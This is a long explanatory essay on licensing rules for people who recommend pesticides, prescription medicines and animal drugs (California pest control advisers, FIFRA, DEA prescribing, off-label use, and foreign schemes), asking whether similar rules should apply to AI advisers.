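# Who May Recommend Dangerous Chemicals: Licensing Rules for Pesticides, Medicines and Animal Drugs, and Whether AI Advisers Should Face Them

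## Why do some laws restrict advice about chemicals, and not only their sale and use?

Pesticides, prescription medicines and animal drugs can injure the people who use them and sometimes other people, so governments control them more tightly than most goods. Many of the rules cover which substances a company may sell, who may buy them and how buyers may use them. Some laws also restrict advice. They forbid unlicensed people to recommend a particular substance for a particular case, or they require a licensed person's order before the substance is supplied. Physicians and veterinarians work under such laws throughout the United States, and agricultural pest control advisers do so in California. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer many of the same questions, and in Utah some take part in prescribing. Legislators therefore have to decide whether the rules for human advisers should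 also apply to general chatbots and specialized AI products.

### Five points of control

An almond grower in California finds spider mites in the orchard and asks someone what to spray. In cases like this, the law can control five acts: approving the product, recommending it, selling it, applying it (or taking it, if it is a medicine) and keeping records.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pesticide regulator, must register a pesticide before a company may sell it. EPA's *Introduction to Pesticide Labels* describes this registration as a license to market the product.

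California regulates pesticide recommendations separately from pesticide sale and use. Under section 12001 of the state's Food and Agricultural Code, nobody may act, or offer to act, as an agricultural pest control adviser without a state license. Section 12003 requires advisers to put every recommendation in writing, including the pest, crop, acreage, dose, suggested timing and a warning of any damage they should foresee. The grower receives a signed copy before the application, and the dealer and applicator also receive copies. Agriculture officials and University of California staff need no license for their official work, but they must still put advice about a specific field in writing.

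California also licenses dealers in agricultural pesticides. Federal law reserves some products, called restricted-use pesticides, for certified applicators and people under their direct supervision. According to EPA's *Restricted Use Products (RUP) Report*, these products could injure applicators or bystanders without added restrictions, and the general public may not buy or use them. Rules on use apply when someone sprays the trees, and exceeding the label's maximum dose is an offense even if the grower bought the product lawfully. The adviser must keep the recommendation for one year, and the dealer must keep all records for four.

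The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Citable Sections Report* (2026), a catalogue of offenses for enforcement staff, has separate entries for advising, selling, using and record-keeping. An adviser whose recommendation conflicts with the registered label commits one offense, and a grower who follows the recommendation commits another.

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) does not make it an offense for a neighbor, a consultant or a website merely to give bad advice about pesticides. Its long list of unlawful acts runs from selling unregistered products to falsifying test data, and it covers sellers whose claims for a product differ substantially from the registered ones. A grower who follows bad advice and departs from the label still breaks federal law.

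Drug law restricts recommendations indirectly, by limiting whose orders a pharmacist may fill. Under the U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products* (2015), a pharmacist may dispense a prescription medicine only on the order of a practitioner licensed to administer it. A friend may suggest an antibiotic, but a pharmacist may not dispense it on that basis. The same section requires a licensed veterinarian's order for prescription animal drugs.

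### Reasons to restrict the recommendation

One reason to license advisers, even where the law already controls products and their use, is that people who ask for advice often cannot judge it. If mites survive a pesticide treatment, the cause may be the wrong product, the wrong dose, the weather or a resistant population, and the grower may never learn which. Similarly, a patient who recovers after taking a recommended medicine might have recovered without it.

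Economists call this asymmetric information. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) bases its model of licensing on it. In the model, workers cannot prove to customers that they have trained, so customers pay a price that reflects the average level of training in the occupation. A worker who trains more than average does not recover the cost, and too few workers train as a result. A license corrects this by making training compulsory.

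Congress put similar reasoning into the drug statute. A medicine needs a prescription if its toxicity, the way it is used or the "collateral measures" that go with it, such as a blood test for liver damage, make it unsafe to use without a licensed practitioner's supervision. The government can lift this requirement when it isn't needed to protect public health, so the restriction depends on what a layperson can safely do alone.

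Laws also restrict advice to protect third parties, who can be harmed even when a grower understands the advice perfectly. Spray drifts onto neighbors, workers go back into treated fields, and residues stay on fruit. Drug residues can remain in meat, milk and eggs. Using antibiotics in people or livestock favors resistant bacteria, which harms future patients. A grower who considers only the value of the crop will give these harms too little weight.

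If the aim is to protect third parties, the case for restricting advice as well as use is mostly practical, since advice harms nobody until someone acts on it. A rule on advice applies before anyone sprays, whereas a penalty for misuse comes after the spray has drifted. One adviser may also serve many farms, so a mistaken belief about a dose can cause the same error on all of them. An AI system with millions of users could spread an error much further.

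The adviser may also profit from the sale. *A Modern Tale of the Fox Guarding the Hen House*, a law review article about California, reports that advisers commonly recommend chemicals they also sell. These sellers count as advisers under section 11410 of the California code, which in its 2020 text covers anyone who offers a recommendation, claims authority on an agricultural use or solicits sales for one. Licensing doesn't remove the profit motive, but it lets the state withdraw an adviser's permission and inspect a written record. Veterinarians can have the same conflict of interest, because federal rules allow them both to prescribe a drug and to dispense it.

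### The economists' objection

Licensing keeps some capable people out of an occupation and lets those inside charge more. Kleiner and Soltas measured these effects by comparing occupations that some US states license and others do not, such as dental assisting, which Minnesota licenses and Wisconsin does not. They estimate that moving an occupation from wholly unlicensed to wholly licensed raises wages by 15 percent and cuts employment by 29 percent. Customers value the licensed service more, but only enough to offset about 80 percent of the price increase. Total surplus, the combined benefit to workers and customers, falls by about 12 percent, and workers bear about 70 percent of the loss.

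These figures are good evidence against licensing in occupations where states disagree about requiring a license, but much weaker evidence about dangerous chemicals. Kleiner and Soltas state that their main findings are uninformative about physicians, whom every state licenses. Extrapolating beyond the states and occupations they could compare, they find that a license in universally licensed occupations raises customers' willingness to pay by 50 percent, enough to make licensing worthwhile on balance. Their model also leaves out harm to third parties and customers who mistakenly undervalue training, both of which they name as possible reasons to require a license. Those reasons are central for pesticides and drugs, so the 12 percent loss is not a sound estimate for this kind of advice.

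Licensing could still leave growers with fewer advisers. If it cut the number by anything close to 29 percent, some growers would wait longer for advice or take it from whoever offered it, including chatbots, which are always available.

### License, certification and registration

Debates about AI advisers use the words "license", "certification" and "registration" freely, but the three requirements forbid different things. A license is legal permission without which an activity is unlawful. The Archbridge Institute's *2025 State Occupational Licensing Index* (2025) generally treats a requirement as a license if a state demands education, experience or an examination before a person may do a job. Certification is a formal finding that someone has met a standard, and by itself it restricts only who may use a title. Under section 3101a of the Vermont Statutes (2020), certification is voluntary,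 and an uncertified person breaks the law only by using the title or the word "certified". Registration puts a person on a list. In the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a person may have to register to practice, but registration does not protect a title.

Pesticide law uses the words "certified" and "registration" for some requirements that are really licenses. Only a "certified" applicator, or someone under that person's supervision, may use restricted-use products, and the "registration" of a pesticide is a license for the product. California's advisers need a state license and must also register with the county every year, under section 12031 of the code. So a proposal to certify AI advisers is incomplete unless it states whether uncertified systems would have to stop giving recommendations. If they could continue, certification would give some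 systems a credential without restricting the others.

The law also has to distinguish recommendations from general information, or people would need a license to write textbooks. Section 11411 of the California Food and Agricultural Code defines a recommendation as any instruction or advice on agricultural use "as to any particular application on any particular piece of property". A summary falls outside the definition if it specifies no use for a designated pest and does not conflict with a label or with state rules. Telling a grower to "spray this product on your north block on Tuesday" is therefore a recommendation, while an article on how miticides work is general information.

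A leaflet that gives a dose for spider mites on almonds is harder to classify. It concerns no particular property, but the exception for summaries does not cover it because it specifies a use for a designated pest. General information is even harder to separate from advice in a conversation, because a grower can begin with a general question and add the crop, the pest and the field one message at a time, until the answers become advice about one orchard.

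### What a label is, and how far it binds

In this field, a label is a legal document, approved by a regulator, that sets out a product's permitted uses, dose and precautions. EPA's Office of Pesticide Programs reviews pesticide labels. The agency first requires data on a product's effects on health and the environment, then makes sure that the label turns its findings into directions on who may use the product, where, how, how much and how often. EPA summarizes this as "the label is the law". A grower may not, for example, spray grapes with a pesticide registered only for apples.

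The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the labels of medicines for people and animals. A company must show that a human medicine is safe and effective for its intended uses. According to the Merck Veterinary Manual's chapter on extra-label drug use, a company must show the same for an animal drug in the species concerned and, if people will eat food from treated animals, that the food is safe.

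Prescribers have far more freedom to depart from a medicine's label than growers have to depart from a pesticide's. Off-label use means using a product in a way its label does not provide for, such as for another disease, at another dose or by another route. FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* says that health care providers generally may prescribe an approved drug off-label when they judge it medically appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* explains that they have this freedom because FDA regulates drug products and has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine. More than half of drug use in cancer treatment is off-label.

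Animal drugs fall between the two. FDA's *The Ins and Outs of Extra-Label Drug Use in Animals* recounts that federal law did not permit off-label (or "extralabel") use in animals until Congress changed the rule in 1994. A veterinarian may now depart from the label when an animal's health is in danger, but only within a veterinarian-client-patient relationship, which normally requires a recent examination or visit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extralabel Drug Use in Animals* (1996) adds stricter conditions for animals raised for food. The veterinarian must set a much longer wait before the meat or milk goes to market, and may not use certain drugs off-label at all, including the fluoroquinolones, antibiotics that doctors also give to people.

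The risk of harm to other people explains much of this pattern. Pesticides spread beyond the person who chose them, and their labels are the most strictly binding. The rules for animal drugs are looser for pets than for livestock, and the reason given is that extralabel use in pets "does not ordinarily pose a threat to the public health". But harm to others doesn't fully explain the rules for human medicine. An off-label antibiotic prescription for a person can also add to resistance, yet federal law leaves that decision to the physician. Deference to the medical profession explains this difference better than any calculation of risk.

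The table compares the three sets of rules. Its drug entries cover prescription products, and its information on who may hold and supply prescription animal drugs comes from the Code of Federal Regulations.

| | Pesticides | Medicines for people | Drugs for animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may advise | FIFRA requires no license; California requires one for agricultural recommendations | Only a licensed practitioner may prescribe | Only a licensed veterinarian may prescribe |
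| Who may supply | Sellers of registered products; restricted-use products may go only to certified applicators or to buyers who will have one apply them | Pharmacists, on a practitioner's prescription | Veterinarians, pharmacies and others with state authority, on a veterinarian's order |
| Is it lawful to depart from the label? | Generally no | Generally yes, for physicians | Yes, for veterinarians, on conditions |

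### Three proposals for AI advisers

Each of the main proposals for AI advisers has a precedent in these rules. Certification would test an AI adviser against a stated standard, as a state examines a candidate for a license. Domain gating would restrict the system's answers by subject, product class or the user's verified credentials, much as the restricted-use rule limits who may buy certain pesticides. Label-binding would allow the system to recommend only what a product's current label permits. California already places this limit on its pest control advisers, but federal law does not place it on physicians.

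## Who may recommend a pesticide?

US federal law lets anyone recommend a pesticide, because FIFRA has no general license for advisers. California has its own detailed licensing system. The European Union, Britain, Quebec and France each have a different system.

### The federal certificate is for applicators

The detailed rules on certified applicators are in Part 171 of the federal pesticide regulations, reproduced in J. J. Keller (2025). Part 171 defines "use" as mixing, loading or applying a pesticide, supervising an application, and related work such as moving opened containers, cleaning equipment and disposing of leftover spray. The definition does not mention choosing a product for somebody else.

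FIFRA's definitions, in govinfo's *Title 7—Agriculture*, divide certified applicators mainly by whose land they treat. A private applicator produces crops or livestock on land that they or their employer owns or rents. Applicators who use restricted products for any other purpose, or on anyone else's property, are generally commercial applicators, and their certificate is harder to get. They must be at least 18 and pass a proctored written examination, using only reference materials the proctor provides. The core examination covers labels, safety, environmental effects, pest identification, equipment and law. Candidates must also meet the standards for a category of work, such as crops, seed treatment, soil fumigation or spraying from aircraft. States, territories and tribes may certify private applicators through a written or oral test, a training course or another system that EPA has approved.

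Unless the label provides otherwise, a competent but uncertified person may apply a restricted-use product under the instructions of a certified applicator, who need not be present but must be "available if and when needed". EPA's *Pesticides; Certification of Pesticide Applicators* (2017) set a minimum age of 18 for these uncertified workers too. Members of a private applicator's immediate family may start at 16 if the work is agricultural.

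Much of the commercial examination covers skills an adviser needs, such as identifying a pest, selecting a product for it and recognizing what leads to pesticide resistance. Yet a consultant who never applies pesticides can recommend a restricted-use product without taking the examination. University extension specialists, who bring research to farmers, fall under Part 171's category for demonstration and research when they show the public how to apply restricted-use products, because they use the products or supervise their use while doing so. A specialist who only recommends the same products needs no federal certificate.

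### The label binds the user, with exceptions

Federal law controls how growers use pesticides mainly through one offense. Under FIFRA's list of unlawful acts, in govinfo's *Title 7—Agriculture*, nobody may use a registered pesticide "in a manner inconsistent with its labeling". The offense covers every registered product, including those sold to the general public, and a user can commit it by accident. Knowing violations are crimes, and according to PolicyRisk's *Title 7, §136l*, a private applicator who commits one faces up to a $1,000 fine and 30 days in jail. For a commercial applicator of restricted-use pesticides, the maximum is $25,000 and a year.

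A pesticide's label is the text on or attached to its container. Its labeling also includes written material that accompanies the product, such as a booklet of directions, and material to which the label refers. The definition excludes current official publications of EPA, the Department of Agriculture, state agricultural colleges and similar bodies, so a university spray guide is not labeling even if a label mentions it. Following such a guide does not excuse a grower who violates the label. Washington State University warns readers of its potato crop protection guide that they must follow the label where the two differ.

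A use can depart from the label's directions without being "inconsistent" with it. Section 2(ee) of FIFRA permits these departures:

- The user may apply a lower dose or concentration than the label specifies, or apply the product less often, unless the label specifically prohibits this.
- The user may treat a pest that the label does not name, provided the label covers the crop, animal or site. EPA can block this by requiring the label to say that the product is for the named pests only.
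- Any application method is allowed if the label neither prohibits it nor limits users to the methods it lists.
- The user may mix the pesticide with fertilizer unless the label prohibits the mixture.
- Uses under separate government permission are lawful. Examples are experimental permits, emergency exemptions and state registrations for special local needs.
- EPA may find that some other use is consistent with the statute's purposes.

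Under the first four, a grower may use less product or aim it at a different pest, but needs government permission to exceed the maximum dose or spray a crop missing from the label. This fits the label's purpose, since EPA has assessed the risks of a given dose on a given crop, and a smaller dose on the same crop should add little to them. An adviser therefore can't settle every question by looking for the pest's name on the label. A miticide whose almond directions list only one species of mite may still be lawful to use on almonds against another.

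### Which advice needs a California license

The scope of California's adviser license depends on the term "agricultural use", which extends well beyond farms. Section 11408 of the *Food and Agricultural Code* defines it as any use of a pesticide or device against pests, with several exceptions. The main exceptions are products packaged for home use, structural pest control (termites in a house, for example), industrial and institutional use, and treatment of an animal pest on a veterinarian's written prescription.

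Parks, cemeteries, golf courses and roadsides remain inside the definition. According to the California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *PUE Program Standards Compendium Volume 1*, a manual for enforcement staff, a landscape architect needs an adviser's license to specify pesticides in the plans for a park, but not in plans for the grounds immediately around a house or shopping center. Someone who recommends releasing predatory insects in an orchard also needs the license, even though no chemical is involved.

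The department reads the statute as applying only to advice given to somebody else. Growers can therefore decide what to spray on their own land without a license, and their employees can help them. The department's chief counsel took this view of internal decisions in 2003, reasoning that people do not advise themselves. According to the manual, such licenses are meant to protect consumers from people who claim skills they lack.

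Public employees need a license even to advise their own agency, except for the agriculture officials and University of California staff whom the code exempts. A greenkeeper at a city-run golf course, for example, needs a license to recommend fungicides for the course, while one at a private course can make the same recommendation without a license. The department says it wants decisions about public land to come from people who know pesticide law and good pest management.

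Shop staff who only ring up sales also do not need the license, as long as they do not make or imply a recommendation. A professional forester may advise on growing trees without the license, but needs it if that advice includes a specific pesticide.

### How an adviser qualifies

The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Agricultural Pest Control Adviser License Packet* (2026) requires applicants to be at least 18 and to meet one of three education requirements. A doctorate in agricultural, biological or natural sciences or in pest management is enough by itself. Applicants with a bachelor's degree in one of those fields must also have completed 42 semester units of core courses. People without a degree can qualify with the same courses and 24 months of relevant work, for instance as a field scout, a farm operator or an assistant to a licensed adviser.

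The 42 units include at least 12 in physical and biological sciences, 9 in crop health, 6 in pest management and 6 in production systems such as horticulture. One pest management course must emphasize integrated pest management, which combines monitoring, biological control and changes in cultivation with selective pesticide use. Applicants need only a C average (2.0) in the core courses.

Applicants then take at least two examinations, one on laws, regulations and basic principles and another on a category they choose: insects and mites, plant diseases, nematodes (microscopic worms), vertebrate pests, weeds, defoliation or plant growth regulators. The pass mark is 70 percent. The application fee is $180 and each examination costs $115, so an attempt costs at least $410, much less than the coursework.

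An adviser must register each year with the agricultural commissioner of the home county and of every other county where the adviser makes recommendations. The code caps the fee at $10 in the home county and $5 elsewhere. Registration adds little to the test of competence, since the state has already examined the adviser. It is useful because the commissioner learns who is advising in the county, can explain the county's policies and can ask for copies of recommendations. County staff cannot attach conditions to a registration, but they may refuse, suspend or revoke it on the grounds that apply to the state license. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation (2026) lists advising without a license and advising without county registration as separate violations.

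The state license normally runs for two years. To renew it, an adviser must complete 40 hours of approved continuing education, at least four of them on pesticide law. Most holders of the state's applicator licenses need only 20. An adviser who does not complete the hours has to apply again and retake the examinations.

### One recommendation, field by field

In this example, an adviser who works for a pesticide dealer inspects the almond grower's orchard on July 6, 2026 and decides that it needs treatment for spider mites. Section 12003 of the California Food and Agricultural Code lists what the written recommendation must contain. The last rows of the table come from section 6556 of the state's regulations, in the California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Chapter 3. Pest Control Operations*. The farm, the dealer, the product and all the numbers are invented.

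| Required item | Entry in the invented recommendation |
|---|---|
| Pesticide and dosage | Miticide M, 16 fluid ounces per acre |
| Pest, by its accepted common name | Pacific spider mite |
| Owner or operator, location and acreage | Rivera Farms, north block, 40 acres |
| Crop | Almonds |
| Schedule or conditions | July 8 to 10, after sunset, in light wind |
| Warning of foreseeable damage | Beehives 300 yards east; a crew is picking grapes in the next field, and the label does not cover grapes |
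| Signature, address, date and business | The adviser's signature and address, July 6, 2026, Valley Orchard Supply |
| Concentration and volume | 16 fluid ounces in 100 gallons of water per acre |
| Waiting periods and label restrictions | Workers stay out for 12 hours; no harvest for 14 days; no grazing in the treated block |
| Criteria for deciding that treatment is needed | Mites on 45 percent of sampled leaves, with few natural predators |
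| Certification on alternatives | The adviser certifies having considered alternatives and measures to reduce environmental harm, and having adopted any that were feasible |

The rate, acreage and total quantities in a recommendation have to be consistent. At 16 fluid ounces per acre, 40 acres need 640 fluid ounces, or five gallons, of product in 4,000 gallons of water. A dealer who saw an order for ten gallons would have reason to question it.

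Some entries require information that isn't on the label. To write the warning, the adviser must know what surrounds the orchard, and the department holds advisers responsible for finding out. Its examples of hazards include beehives, bodies of water, schools, livestock and nearby crops for which the pesticide is not registered. The adviser must also state the harvest interval, because the department considers "see label" inadequate.

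The business name tells the grower that this adviser works for the company selling the miticide. None of the required items would reveal whether the adviser earns a commission on the sale. (Whether commissions increase pesticide use is a separate, empirical question.)

### Who sees the recommendation, and what they must do

The grower must receive a signed copy in time to use it in deciding whether to treat. The dealer and the applicator must receive their copies by the time the pesticide is delivered. If the adviser doesn't know who the dealer and applicator will be, the grower gets their copies.

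The dealer's copy of the recommendation allows a second check, because section 6564 of the regulations forbids a dealer to sell a pesticide when its labeling conflicts with the recommendation. Suppose the label for Miticide M allows at most 20 fluid ounces per acre and the adviser writes 26. The adviser has already broken the law, the dealer must refuse the sale, and the grower would commit an offense by spraying at that rate. If the adviser writes 10 instead, section 2(ee) permits the lower dose under federal law unless the label prohibits it, though that dose may not control the mites.

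For each sale, dealers must also keep either a copy of the adviser's recommendation or an invoice stating that the seller neither made nor received one. They must keep these documents for two years, and their records of purchases, sales and distribution for four. Advisers must keep their own copies for one year, or two for certain high-emission products, and must give the county commissioner a copy immediately on request.

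These short periods limit what an inspector can reconstruct. A commissioner investigating damage discovered 18 months after a spraying might find the dealer's copy but not the adviser's.

A paper trail also depends on someone having written a recommendation, and California growers need one from a licensed adviser only when particular regulations or some local permit conditions require it. Otherwise, they may write a work order, which tells a pest control business how to carry out a decision the grower has already made. A work order can be very simple, but for a restricted material that needs a permit, it must contain everything a recommendation would.

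So California restricts who may give advice much more than it restricts growers who act without it. A grower can read a leaflet, ask a chatbot or rely on last year's experience, and then write the work order without a license. The grower must still follow the label rule and any permit requirements, but no qualified person has to consider whether the orchard should be sprayed at all.

### When California can discipline an adviser

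Under section 12023 of the code, the director of the Department of Pesticide Regulation may refuse, suspend or revoke a license if an adviser fails to put a recommendation in writing, makes false or fraudulent statements in one, or breaks the state's pesticide laws or regulations. The director may also do so for "unprofessional conduct", which means repeatedly recommending pesticides or methods that do not work, or clearly excessive use of a pesticide.

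The standard for poor judgment is rather forgiving because it requires repetition. An adviser who once recommends a lawful but useless product has not committed unprofessional conduct under this definition, but a single recommendation that conflicts with the label is a violation and can be grounds for suspension. This division is sensible because it is hard to know why a treatment failed. An inspector can compare a dose with a label in minutes, but usually needs a pattern of cases to show that an adviser's judgment is poor.

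### Other designs: certificates, prescriptions and separation

The European Union sets minimum requirements for pesticide advisers and sellers in the same law. Directive 2009/128/EC, on the sustainable use of pesticides, defines an adviser as someone with adequate knowledge who advises on pest management and safe pesticide use professionally or as part of a commercial service, including public advisers and sales agents. Article 5 requires member states to provide access to training for professional users, distributors and advisers, and to run systems that certify their knowledge. Under Article 6, distributors who sell to professional users must have enough certified staff available at the time of sale to inform customers about use, risks and safety. They may sell products for professional use only to buyers who hold a certificate.

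Unlike California's statute, the directive contains no general ban on advice from people without a certificate, so the strength of the rule depends on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would have required professional users to consult an independent adviser at least once a year. The European Parliament rejected the proposal in November 2023 and the Commission withdrew it in 2024, which left the 2009 directive in place.

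After leaving the EU, Britain kept its version of these rules, the Plant Protection Products (Sustainable Use) Regulations 2012. People who sell or recommend farm pesticides there usually qualify through BASIS, an independent body that the industry helped establish in 1978. Its Certificate in Crop Protection tests knowledge of pests, products and law, and members of its professional register must keep up their training. The legal duty falls mainly on distributors, who must have certified staff. Agronomists who sell nothing face pressure to qualify largely from employers, customers and farm assurance schemes, which audit farms for food buyers. BASIS is therefore closer to a certification scheme than to California's licensing, though nearly everyone in the trade may treat its certificate as essential.

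Quebec's rule applies to particular products and is the closest of these designs to a medical prescription. Amendments to the province's pesticide regulations, which took effect in stages from March 2018, cover five active ingredients: the herbicide atrazine, the insecticide chlorpyrifos and three neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides harmful to bees. To use them on a farm, a grower needs a written justification from an agronomist who belongs to the province's professional order. The agronomist must identify the problem and consider alternatives before concluding that the pesticide is warranted. The grower also needs the agronomist's prescription to buy the product. The rule extends to seeds coated with the three neonicotinoids, which farmers often plant as a routine precaution before anyone has found a pest.

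Unlike a California grower, a Quebec grower cannot replace the agronomist's document with a private decision, at least for the listed products. But the rule adds a professional step to every such purchase and gives no protection against bad advice about other pesticides.

France went furthest in dealing with the adviser's financial interest. It already required approval for businesses that sold pesticides or advised on them, and an ordinance of April 2019 barred them from doing both from January 1, 2021, so a cooperative that had done both had to choose one. Farmers also had to obtain "strategic advice" on reducing their pesticide use, normally twice in five years, from an adviser independent of sellers.

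French legislators reversed much of this in 2025. The law of August 11, 2025, known as the Duplomb law, allowed distributors to advise again and made strategic advice optional. It kept the ban on advice by pesticide manufacturers.

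## Who may prescribe a medicine for a person?

A California almond grower can usually decide alone to spray the orchard, but even a well-informed patient needs a prescriber's order to get a prescription medicine from a pharmacist. In the United States, the FDA decides which medicines need such an order, and the states decide who may give one. For medicines that people may misuse or become addicted to, the prescriber also needs a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

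### FDA, the states and DEA

Under section 353(b) of the U.S. Code, a medicine is prescription-only if it is unsafe to use without a licensed practitioner's supervision, or if its FDA approval limits it to use under professional supervision. Its label must carry the symbol "Rx only". Manufacturers may not put the symbol on a medicine that needs no prescription, even as a precaution. If a pharmacist dispenses a prescription medicine without a valid order, the law treats the medicine as misbranded.

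The section's phrase "practitioner licensed by law" leaves states to decide, through their licensing laws, which professions may prescribe. Utah's AI pilots rely on this authority, and H.R. 238, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would extend the federal wording to some AI systems. A physician must typically earn a medical degree, pass a three-part national examination and complete at least a year of supervised hospital training, far more than California requires of a pest control adviser.

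The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs with a potential for abuse into five schedules. Schedule I is for substances with no accepted medical use, such as heroin, and physicians may not prescribe them. Schedule II includes oxycodone and the stimulants used for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Schedules III to V cover drugs with less potential for abuse, including benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Valium) and buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. Anyone who makes, distributes or dispenses controlled substances must register with DEA unless exempt. DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) explains that "dispensing" includes prescribing. The registration depends on state permission, so a physician who loses the state license can lose the registration too.

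### One prescription, from consultation to pharmacy

Suppose a woman breaks her wrist, and her physician considers prescribing three days of oxycodone. The first check is the consultation, in which the physician should ask about her pain, her other medicines, any breathing problems and any history of addiction, and consider whether a milder drug would do. No official reviews this judgment at the time.

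The physician then looks her up in the state's prescription drug monitoring program, a database of the controlled substances that pharmacies have dispensed to each patient. Most states require this check before prescribing an opioid. If three other physicians have prescribed her oxycodone this month, the database should show it.

A prescription for a Schedule II drug must be written, on paper or electronically, although the statute reproduced by OpenJurist allows an oral one in emergencies. The prescription must identify the patient and state the drug, strength, quantity, directions and physician's DEA number.

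The pharmacist confirms that the prescriber has authority to order the drug, checks the dose against her age and allergies, and looks for other drugs that would be dangerous in combination, such as a sleeping pill that would slow her breathing further. If something looks wrong, the pharmacist can call the physician or refuse to dispense. The label lists the pharmacy, the prescriber, the directions, and any cautions in the prescription. She can't get a refill, because federal law forbids refills of Schedule II drugs.

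A physician prescribing an ordinary antibiotic would not need the DEA number or the database search. The pharmacist would still check the order and could refill it only if the physician had authorized refills.

Pharmacists have a legal duty to check prescriptions for controlled substances. eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription*, the current text of 21 CFR 1306.04, places the main responsibility for proper prescribing on the practitioner and a "corresponding responsibility" on the pharmacist. A pharmacist who knowingly fills an order written outside professional treatment faces penalties, as does the person who wrote it. Pharmacy Times' *Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* (2019) describes both prescribers and pharmacists as gatekeepers.

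A pharmacist has less information than the physician who wrote the prescription. The pharmacist can catch a tenfold overdose but rarely sees the X-ray or the physician's notes, and so will usually miss a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, a California pesticide dealer can compare a dose with the label but hasn't seen the orchard.

### "Legitimate medical purpose" and the prescriber's state of mind

Under 21 CFR 1306.04, a prescription for a controlled substance is valid only if a practitioner issues it "for a legitimate medical purpose" while acting "in the usual course of his professional practice". An order that fails this standard is not legally a prescription, and a physician who writes such an order can face the same charge as a street dealer.

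The Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Moore* (1975) that a DEA registration does not protect such a physician. According to Justia's summary, the defendant prescribed large quantities of methadone without adequate examinations and charged patients by the amount prescribed. Most cases are less clear, because physicians disagree about how much opioid a patient in chronic pain should have, and a prescriber may be careless or out of date without being a drug dealer.

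*Ruan v. United States* (2022, reproduced on FindLaw) settled what prosecutors must prove about a prescriber's state of mind. Juries had convicted two physicians, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, of unlawfully distributing controlled substances. Ruan received more than 20 years in prison and Kahn received 25. The judge told Ruan's jury that a physician acts lawfully when prescribing in good faith and in accordance with generally accepted medical standards. That instruction allowed the jury to convict a physician who sincerely misunderstood those standards.

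The Supreme Court held that this was not enough for a crime of acting "knowingly or intentionally". Once a defendant produces evidence of having been authorized to prescribe, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the conduct was unauthorized or intended it to be. The government had argued that prosecutors need only prove that the physician made no objectively reasonable attempt to stay within the bounds of medicine. The Court rejected this because guilt would then depend on the mind of a hypothetical reasonable doctor. It sent Ruan's and Kahn's cases back for the appeals courts to reconsider the jury instructions, without acquitting either doctor.

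Justice Alito, concurring in the judgment, would have required the physician to prove authorization as a defense. But he also thought that good faith should protect a physician who makes negligent or even reckless mistakes, because such a person is "simply acting as a bad doctor".

Under *Ruan*, physicians may not set their own prescribing standards. In *United States v. Ball* (FindLaw), decided in July 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Kirsten Ball, a physician who had prescribed large quantities of oxycodone from a home office. Ball argued that the jury should have measured the prescriptions against "her" professional practice, a word the trial judge had removed from the instructions. The appeals court rejected this argument because the profession's standards determine whether a prescription is authorized, while the defendant's own knowledge determines whether an unauthorized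 one is a crime. Jurors may infer that knowledge from the facts, and the more unreasonable a claimed belief is, the less likely they are to accept that the physician held it.

FDA Law Blog's *Good Doc, Bad Doc* (2022) pointed out that the decision also affects pharmacists, because they have a corresponding responsibility for the prescriptions they fill. The decision leaves carelessness in both professions mainly to licensing boards, civil lawsuits and DEA's power over registrations.

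### Why physicians may depart from the label

FDA explains that it approves a drug as "safe" when the benefits outweigh the risks for the use it reviewed, even if the drug has side effects. If the label omits a use, FDA may never have assessed it, perhaps because no company applied. A manufacturer has little reason to pay for a new trial of an old medicine that competitors also sell. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a drug tested in adults and prescribed to children, who would otherwise often have to go without medicine.

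This freedom allows doctors to prescribe on weaker evidence. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford examined prescribing of 160 drugs in US office practice in 2001 and estimated that 21 percent of it was off-label. They found little or no scientific support for 73 percent of that off-label use.

Physicians answer for these decisions mainly under malpractice law. According to *Off-Label Use*, guidance from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, the standard is what similarly trained practitioners would do, not what the manufacturer recommends. An injured patient must show that the physician fell below that standard and that the failure caused the injury. An off-label prescription doesn't prove negligence by itself, although the patient's lawyer may use the label's warnings as evidence. A physician who follows the label can still be negligent, for example by ignoring a patient's kidney disease.

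State licensing boards can act even if no patient sues. They can investigate complaints, order retraining, restrict what a physician prescribes or revoke the license. Hospitals and insurers add their own limits, often by refusing to stock or pay for a drug outside certain uses. Apart from these limits, most restraints on physicians apply after they prescribe, whereas a pesticide label restricts the grower in advance.

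FDA does control some prescribing directly, through safety programs for a few high-risk medicines. These programs can require prescribers to complete training or enroll first. The program for isotretinoin, an acne medicine that causes severe birth defects, requires pregnancy tests for patients who could become pregnant. Congress has also made it a crime to distribute human growth hormone for uses the government has not authorized.

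### Tighter rules for the manufacturer

A physician may prescribe an antidepressant off-label for a child, but a manufacturer that promotes the same use risks prosecution. A company's promotion is evidence of the use it intends for the drug, and the drug is misbranded if its label lacks adequate directions for that use. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $3 billion to resolve several federal claims, including one that it had promoted the antidepressant Paxil for patients under 18.

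The manufacturer profits from every additional patient, while the physician is supposed to choose for one patient, who can sue. A company that could freely advertise unapproved uses would also have less reason to test them, because it could win approval for one narrow use and then sell the drug for many others.

The case against a strict ban on off-label promotion is that manufacturers often hold the best data on their own drugs, and physicians who may lawfully prescribe off-label need good information. Free-speech law has moved somewhat in the companies' favor. In 2012, a federal appeals court overturned a sales representative's conviction for promoting an off-label use, holding that the government could not punish someone for such speech alone when the use itself was lawful. Pew Charitable Trusts (2017) reported that FDA was seeking public comment on when, if ever, companies should be able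 to promote unapproved uses. In January 2025, the agency finalized guidance on how firms may give health professionals scientifically sound publications about such uses, provided they disclose that FDA has not approved the uses.

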